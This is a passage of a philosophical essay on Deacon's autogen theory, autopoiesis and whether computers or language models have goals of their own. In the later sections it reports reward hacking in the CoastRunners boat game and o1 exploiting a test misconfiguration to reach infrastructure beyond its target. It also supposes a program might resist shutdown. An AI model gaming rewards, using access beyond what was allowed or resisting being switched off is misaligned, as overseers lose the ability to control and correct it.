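But many seeds stay closed until conditions suit them, whereas the simple autogen breaks at random, whether or not its catalysts have anything nearby to use. It does more than a hurricane to protect its supplies, because it stops consuming them when it closes, but nothing keeps it closed when they are scarce. Deacon and colleagues propose a variant in which a and d bind to the outside of the shell and weaken it, so that it tends to break where they are plentiful. Autogens of this kind would reproduce more successfully and spread. The variant is a better candidate for having a goal than the original, because its behaviour depends on conditions that affect its survival.

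García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that both the individual autogen and its lineage benefit, each identified by the unbroken continuity of the hologenic constraint. This is less convincing if shells form from a shared pool of catalysts, as the timing suggests they might. No new shell would then continue one particular old shell, and there would be no separate lineages to inherit the benefit.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon anticipate the objection that words such as "memory" and "representation" are only metaphors here. They use "representation" as biologists do when they say that DNA represents a protein, without implying a mind, and they say that the autogen literally re-presents its form in new molecules. "Memory" is reasonable in that limited sense. "Discrimination" is harder to defend, because they say that the system must be able to compare its broken and intact states, with the hologenic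 constraint as the standard. Nothing in the chemistry makes that comparison. The molecules a and d reach the catalysts only when the shell is broken, just as rain gets into a house only when the roof leaks.

### Autopoiesis and closure of constraints

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a different account of self-producing systems in the early 1970s, based on what they called *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network going and set it apart as a unit in space. In a cell, for example, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism together. Maturana and Varela at first denied that such systems have purposes, and said that purposes belong only to observers' descriptions of them. Varela later changed his mind. In a paper published in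 2002, after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that purpose is intrinsic to life.

Deacon and colleagues object that autopoiesis assumes the unity it should explain. A container must let in enough material to sustain the reactions inside without letting the catalysts escape. A growing cell must also coordinate membrane production with its other processes, since doubling its volume while keeping its shape requires its surface to grow by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. The autogen avoids these problems because its catalysis stops when the shell closes. But cells grow and metabolise behind an intact membrane, so the autogen does not show how they solve these problems.

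A simulation suggests that this kind of coordination may need less than Deacon and colleagues suppose. *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023) starts with four kinds of particle in random positions: precursors, catalysts, intermediaries and surfactants (soap-like molecules). Reactions and forces between the particles were enough to produce vesicles that grew, repaired themselves and reproduced. Those reactions and forces were chosen for the model, so the result is little evidence of how likely such vesicles are in nature.

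Maturana and Varela excluded sets of mutually catalytic molecules from autopoiesis because such sets do not make their own boundary. García-Valdecasas also objects that this exclusion is arbitrary, since their theory defines life by its organisation and not by its materials. Without the exclusion, autopoiesis would cover reactions that have no goals. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (2024) also reconsiders whether a self-producing system needs a spatial boundary, using a three-dimensional simulation inspired by dendrites. Dropping the boundary requirement would strengthen García-Valdecasas's objection, because sets of catalysts would then be harder to exclude.

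A more recent theory, *closure of constraints*, set out by Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio in 2015, is closer to Deacon's. They define a constraint as something that affects a process while remaining unchanged by it over the time the process takes. Blood vessels direct the blood and are essentially unchanged by a minute's flow, but over months other processes have to maintain them. A set of constraints is closed when each depends on another in the set and helps to maintain another. Kauffman (2020), in *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"*, calls the cycle of work and constraint in cells "constraint closure".

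García-Valdecasas argues that closure doesn't account for the individual or its benefit. Constraints could depend on one another without forming an individual, so he thinks a higher-order constraint must unify them. He also says that contributing to a result is not the same as having it as a purpose, since a heart is necessary for heart attacks but doesn't exist to produce them.

Defenders of closure have good answers. Mossio and Bich already base their account of purpose on self-maintenance, and for them the beneficiary is the organism that maintains itself. Alvaro Moreno and Mossio suggest that closure itself defines a biological individual, which would make a further unifying constraint unnecessary. The example of heart attacks is not a problem for closure accounts either, because heart attacks do nothing to maintain the organism.

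The autogen is itself close to an example of closure, since its catalysts make the shell and the shell preserves the catalysts. Described this way, "hologenic constraint" looks like a new name for closure in a two-process system. García-Valdecasas thinks the real difference is that the autogen's processes also restrain each other, which keeps the system from using itself up. This is a useful addition to mutual support, but closure theorists can accommodate it. In a 2016 account of biological regulation by Bich, Mossio and two colleagues, some constraints modify others as conditions change. García-Valdecasas also concedes that individuality, the beneficiary and the higher-order constraint are only implicit in *Incomplete Nature*, and that Deacon developed them in later work.

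### From the autogen to minds

An autogen has no genes. Its organisation is spread across all its molecules, which limits how complex it can become. With four kinds of molecule there are six pairs that might react. With twenty there are 190, and most of their reactions would be useless or harmful. Deacon and colleagues suggest how a template like DNA or RNA could help. They imagine autogens that use nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, to carry energy. When the shell closes, the nucleotides link into a chain, and catalysts attach to different places along it. When the shell opens, neighbouring catalysts come off at about the same time and are more likely to work together. Chains that favour useful reactions would then leave more copies.

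Deacon and colleagues call this scenario "fanciful" and offer it only to illustrate a principle. They assume that autogens can make nucleotides and copy the chain, though copying is one of the hardest problems for any theory of how genes began. The substrate-sensitive shell requires much weaker assumptions, because weak binding that makes a structure more fragile is ordinary chemistry.

In the book's last chapters, on sentience and consciousness, Deacon distinguishes levels of sentience. A single cell responds to what threatens or supports it, and an animal with a brain has a further kind of sentience that is not the sum of its neurons' sentience. He can therefore answer McGinn's question about liver cells and amoebas by saying that a cell can be sentient in this limited sense without having an animal's experience. He suggests that thoughts begin as self-organised patterns of activity across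 many neurons, and connects emotion with the work of forming and sustaining those patterns.

These chapters don't give a model of the brain comparable to the autogen, with components and reactions that someone could try to build. They also don't explain why the work of sustaining a pattern of neural activity should feel like anything. García-Valdecasas and Deacon wrote in 2024 that an adequate account of how purpose in molecules developed into purpose in minds "will require considerable future theoretical and empirical investigation".

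## Why Deacon holds that computers have no goals of their own

A thermostat set to 20 degrees might switch the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer and the room stays near 20. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a device detects a departure from a target and acts to reduce it. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, three founders of cybernetics, argued that feedback could also explain purposeful behaviour in animals. A thermostat would then have a purpose in the same sense as an animal, though a simpler one.

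Deacon and colleagues argue that a thermostat has no goal of its own, for two reasons. First, the householder chooses the temperature, and the thermostat would hold 12 degrees just as well as 20. Second, holding the temperature does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. Its parts wear out, and somebody has to replace them. A human body, by contrast, depends on staying near 37 degrees. If its core cools below about 28, the heart may stop pumping, and then the body loses the organs that regulate its temperature.

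In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomic" for end-directed behaviour, leaving open where the direction comes from. A biologist who uses it can say that a sea turtle swims to the beach and lays its eggs, without saying that it swims there *in order to* lay them. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, who give this example, complain that the word avoids the problem of purpose instead of solving it. But it is useful for describing computers. A chess program's moves are plainly directed at checkmate, and calling them teleonomic leaves open whether winning is the program's own goal.

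Some machines regulate conditions that they depend on. NASA's Mars rover Spirit had thermostatically controlled heaters to protect its batteries and electronics from the cold. In 2009 it got stuck in sand and could not tilt its solar panels towards the winter sun. It probably had too little power to keep itself warm, and NASA lost contact in March 2010. Until then, its temperature control had helped to keep the whole rover working, including the heaters. The contrast with body temperature must therefore rest on the fact that Spirit could not make or repair a heater.

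### The argument

Deacon discusses computers at several points in the book. His argument amounts to this:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if it can benefit from reaching it, which requires that its own persistence be at stake.
2. Only teleodynamic systems can benefit in this way.
3. Computation passes on constraints that people have imposed, and generates none that maintain the machine.
4. So a computer's goals belong to the people who make and use it.

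The literary scholar Katherine Hayles attacks the requirement for a self-maintaining beneficiary, though she is writing about meaning more than goals. She calls it "biologism" to assume that whatever was necessary for life to begin is also necessary for a computer to create meanings. Computers appeared after people and develop in partnership with them. One of her examples is a tree that withdraws its sap when autumn temperatures fall, and so prepares for a winter that hasn't come. A heating controller that starts the boiler because frost is forecast also responds to weather that hasn't come. If the tree is interpreting a sign, it seems arbitrary to deny that the controller is too just because it isn't alive.

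This is a good objection to Deacon's claims about meaning. But Hayles agrees that computers are not autonomous, and a machine could interpret signs without having anything at stake.

A goal set by someone else may also still be one's own. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and the herding serves the shepherd, but the dog still wants to herd. Similarly, our bodies keep their temperature at 37 degrees, though nobody chose that target. So the householder's setting of the dial cannot be the only reason a thermostat lacks a goal of its own. The argument has to rest on benefit, which the autogen model leaves largely unexplained.

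### Could training supply a purpose?

The selected-effects theory holds that a history of selection is enough to give something a function. If so, a system may not need to maintain itself to have one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the theory to behaviour learned by trial and error, and Justin Garson extended it to neural connections that survive competition in a developing brain. The theory could seemingly also be extended to artificial neural networks.

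A neural network contains many adjustable values, called weights. To train a language model, an algorithm compares the model's predictions of the next word with real text. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the error is usually measured as −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If a change in the weights raises the probability to 0.4, the error falls to about 0.92. After trillions of words, the weights have the values they do because of how they affect prediction. This differs from natural selection, since the algorithm calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying variants at random. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because a program tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

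In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) argue that the theory leaves out the work organisms do, because selection needs more variants than can survive and organisms must work to produce them. They also argue that the theory leads to a vicious regress. If a heart has a function only because earlier hearts did something useful, and those hearts had a function only because of still earlier ones, tracing functions back this way never reaches the work that made pumping useful. They would instead identify a function at each moment by the work an organism is doing against its own decay, much as physicists assign a moving object a velocity at each instant. For example, one can measure the rate of the work that keeps a mammal warm and compare it with the rate at which heat escapes through its skin.

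The regress seems answerable because the series has a beginning. The earliest hearts moved fluid, and this helped the animals that had them before it was any heart's function. Later hearts have the function because of that effect.

The point about work is stronger, but it doesn't rule out functions in networks. Training takes a lot of work, which power stations and chips supply, and none of it rebuilds the chips. García-Valdecasas and Deacon could conclude that nothing in a network has a function for the network. A selected-effects theorist could still say that part of a network has the function of matching closing brackets to opening ones, if training preserved that part because it matched them. This wouldn't show that matching brackets is good for the network, so Deacon's question about who benefits would remain.

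### What a computation produces

Deacon writes that "computation only transfers extrinsically imposed constraints from substrate to substrate" (p. 498, quoted in Hayles). He also calls computation a "descriptive gloss", and a simple circuit shows what might be right about this. An AND gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually read high as 1 and low as 0, so the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they read high as 0 and low as 1 instead, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes the same circuit an OR gate. Which computation it performs therefore depends on how people read the voltages. But if the gate controls a motor that shuts a door, the door shuts under the same conditions however people read them.

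The book also describes computers as "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves" (p. 100). This description suits a payroll program, in which someone wrote every rule, but it fits trained networks badly, because people write the training procedure and choose the data but don't write the weights. Deacon could answer that a language model's constraints come from the text, and so still from people. That answer doesn't work for AlphaGo Zero, a program the company DeepMind described in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its designers imposed the rules and the reward for winning, but the strategy that narrowed its choice of moves was new, so the word "only" in Deacon's sentence is wrong.

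On page 525, Deacon says that a completed computation produces only a physical rearrangement of matter and energy in the device. Hayles finds this absurd, since the work computers now do would arguably occupy all 7.4 billion people full time. Her comparison shows how much computers do for people, but a crane also does the work of many people without maintaining itself.

Computers do repair some of their own constraints. Hayles mentions a 1990s IBM study suggesting that cosmic rays cause about one error a month in every 256 megabytes of memory. At that rate, a machine with 64 gigabytes would have more than eight errors a day. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that a circuit can use to locate and correct a flipped bit. But the circuit cannot build its own replacement when it burns out, whereas an autogen's catalysts would help make more catalysts. Deacon's premise is defensible if "maintain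 the machine" means rebuilding the parts that do the maintaining.

Even if Deacon's premises support the claim that a computer has no goals of its own, they don't show that the goals it pursues belong to its makers and users. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race. The designers had wanted it to race, so the circling was not their goal, and if Deacon is right, it was not the program's own goal either.

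### Simulated autogens and real ones

Deacon would probably say that an autogen simulated on a computer has no goals. In the Hunger for Wholeness podcast interview *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, he points out that a simulation of the solar system contains no gravity and no mass. He calls artificial intelligence "the simulation of intelligence" for the same reason, and says that whatever value or truth it has is what people impose on it.

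A simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. Deacon's theory seems to imply that simulated goals, like simulated storms, aren't real, because it defines goals through physical work. Yet Deacon and colleagues describe the autogen's unifying constraint, which can outlast its molecules, as "formal". If only the form matters, it is hard to see why the charges in a memory chip couldn't have that form too.

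The best reply is that the catalysts and shell of a real autogen direct the flow of energy that rebuilds them. In the simulation by Leijnen and colleagues, the processor moves the particles according to a program, and it works just as well whether the simulated shells hold together or fall apart.

Self-copying programs are a harder case. In Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray's system from the early 1990s, short programs competed for space in a computer's memory. Ray started with an 80-instruction program that copied itself. Mutations produced 45-instruction parasites, which lacked the copying code and used their neighbours' instead. The copying was real, not simulated, because a copy of a program is itself a program, so these lineages persisted partly because of their own effects. But they depended on a machine they did nothing to maintain, rather as a virus depends on a cell, and because of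 that dependence they probably have no goals of their own by Deacon's criteria.

A system doesn't need living tissue to have goals of its own. Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that a great many physical processes could be organised in the way an autogen is, so an artefact that rebuilt its own parts, including the chips that controlled the rebuilding, might have such goals. As with the sheepdog, they would be its own even though people had designed it.

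The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a prominent defender of the view that minds are a kind of machine, reviewed the book in 2013. According to Omniorthogonal's *romantic science or something missing* (2014), a blog post that quotes the review, Dennett divided thinkers into an "Enlightenment" side, which included himself, Darwin and Turing, and a "Romantic" side, which included Kauffman, Juarrero, Maturana, Varela and even Fodor, a harsh critic of Deacon. Dennett granted that the book had moved him in the Romantic direction and had him "re-examining fundamental working assumptions". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he took seriously Deacon's point that existing computers depend on people for their energy, upkeep and purpose, but he still thought that artificial minds were possible in principle. Since Deacon allows that minds could be made of other materials, their main disagreement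 may be about how much today's computers have in common with brains.

### Acting toward an end

A system without goals of its own can still be very good at reaching an end. In September 2024 OpenAI described a security test in which its model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text. Because of a fault in the test, the target program was not running. The model scanned the network and found a configuration mistake that gave it access to the software that managed the test. It investigated why the target had failed to start. After failing to fix the problem, it launched a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text.

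Retrieving the text did nothing to maintain the model or the computers it ran on, so on Deacon's account, o1 acted toward an end without having an end of its own. But that gives no reason to expect such a system to stop at an obstacle, since a guided missile also pursues its target without benefiting from hitting it. A program might even resist being switched off, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task.

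Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, uses "goal" much more broadly than Deacon. In a framework he published in 2022, he places clocks, thermostats, dogs and people on one continuum, according to what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing what a clock does means altering its mechanism, but a thermostat needs only a new setting. Dogs respond to rewards, and people can also respond to reasons. Levin compares agents, including groups of cells, by how far their goals extend in space and time. In 2012 his laboratory reported that tadpoles whose eyes and other facial structures started out in the wrong places often developed nearly normal faces, as the parts moved along unusual routes.

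Deacon can easily accept that the tadpoles have goals, since they are alive. He and Levin disagree about the thermostat. Levin asks what a system can achieve and how flexibly it does so, which experiments can test, while Deacon asks whether achieving it is good for the system. Levin's approach is more useful for predicting what an AI agent will do. It doesn't settle whether anything matters to the agent, but Deacon's only test for that is whether the system maintains itself.

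### Language models

Deacon has since applied his ideas to language models. *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025) rejects both the idea that these models are autonomous intelligences and the idea that they are "mere programmed mimicry". This view is more generous than calling computers conduits for programmers. The paper compares the models to DNA, which preserves patterns useful to a cell without being alive, citing four features.

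*Compression* means keeping regularities in a smaller form. The smallest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At two bytes per weight and about four bytes of text per token, that is 16 gigabytes of weights from 60 terabytes of text. *Decompression* turns the stored patterns back into something active. Cells do this when they use DNA to make proteins, and people do it when they obtain text from a model and interpret it. *Externalisation* means that the store is separate from the activity it came from, as a model's weights are separate from the conversations and books it was trained on. *Recursion* means that the results feed back, as when someone develops an idea from a model and a later model may be trained on what that person writes.

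Pourdavood and colleagues call the stored patterns "fossils" of meaningful activity and say that they become meaningful only when people reinterpret them. This is plausible for a poem but less clear for an agent that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after an error without anyone reading the code. Deacon could say that the code has effects but no meaning until someone reads it. But the code already guides action before then, which makes the model less like a fossil and more like DNA in a working cell.

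Deacon takes a harsher line in *AI Is a “Deep Fake of Intelligence”*, an interview with Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory. He argues that language models convincingly simulate language without wanting or knowing anything, or caring about what is true. The comparison with a deepfake, a fabricated but realistic video, works better for wanting and caring than for intelligence. A fake video of a surgeon cannot remove an appendix, but a language model can write a program that works even if the model wants nothing.

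Deacon still thinks AI can be useful. In Hunger for Wholeness' *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, he compares it to the reflection that Narcissus mistook for another person, and adds that mirrors are useful to people who know they are mirrors. He also agrees with Socrates that writing weakens memory, but points out that people today know what Socrates thought because somebody wrote it down.
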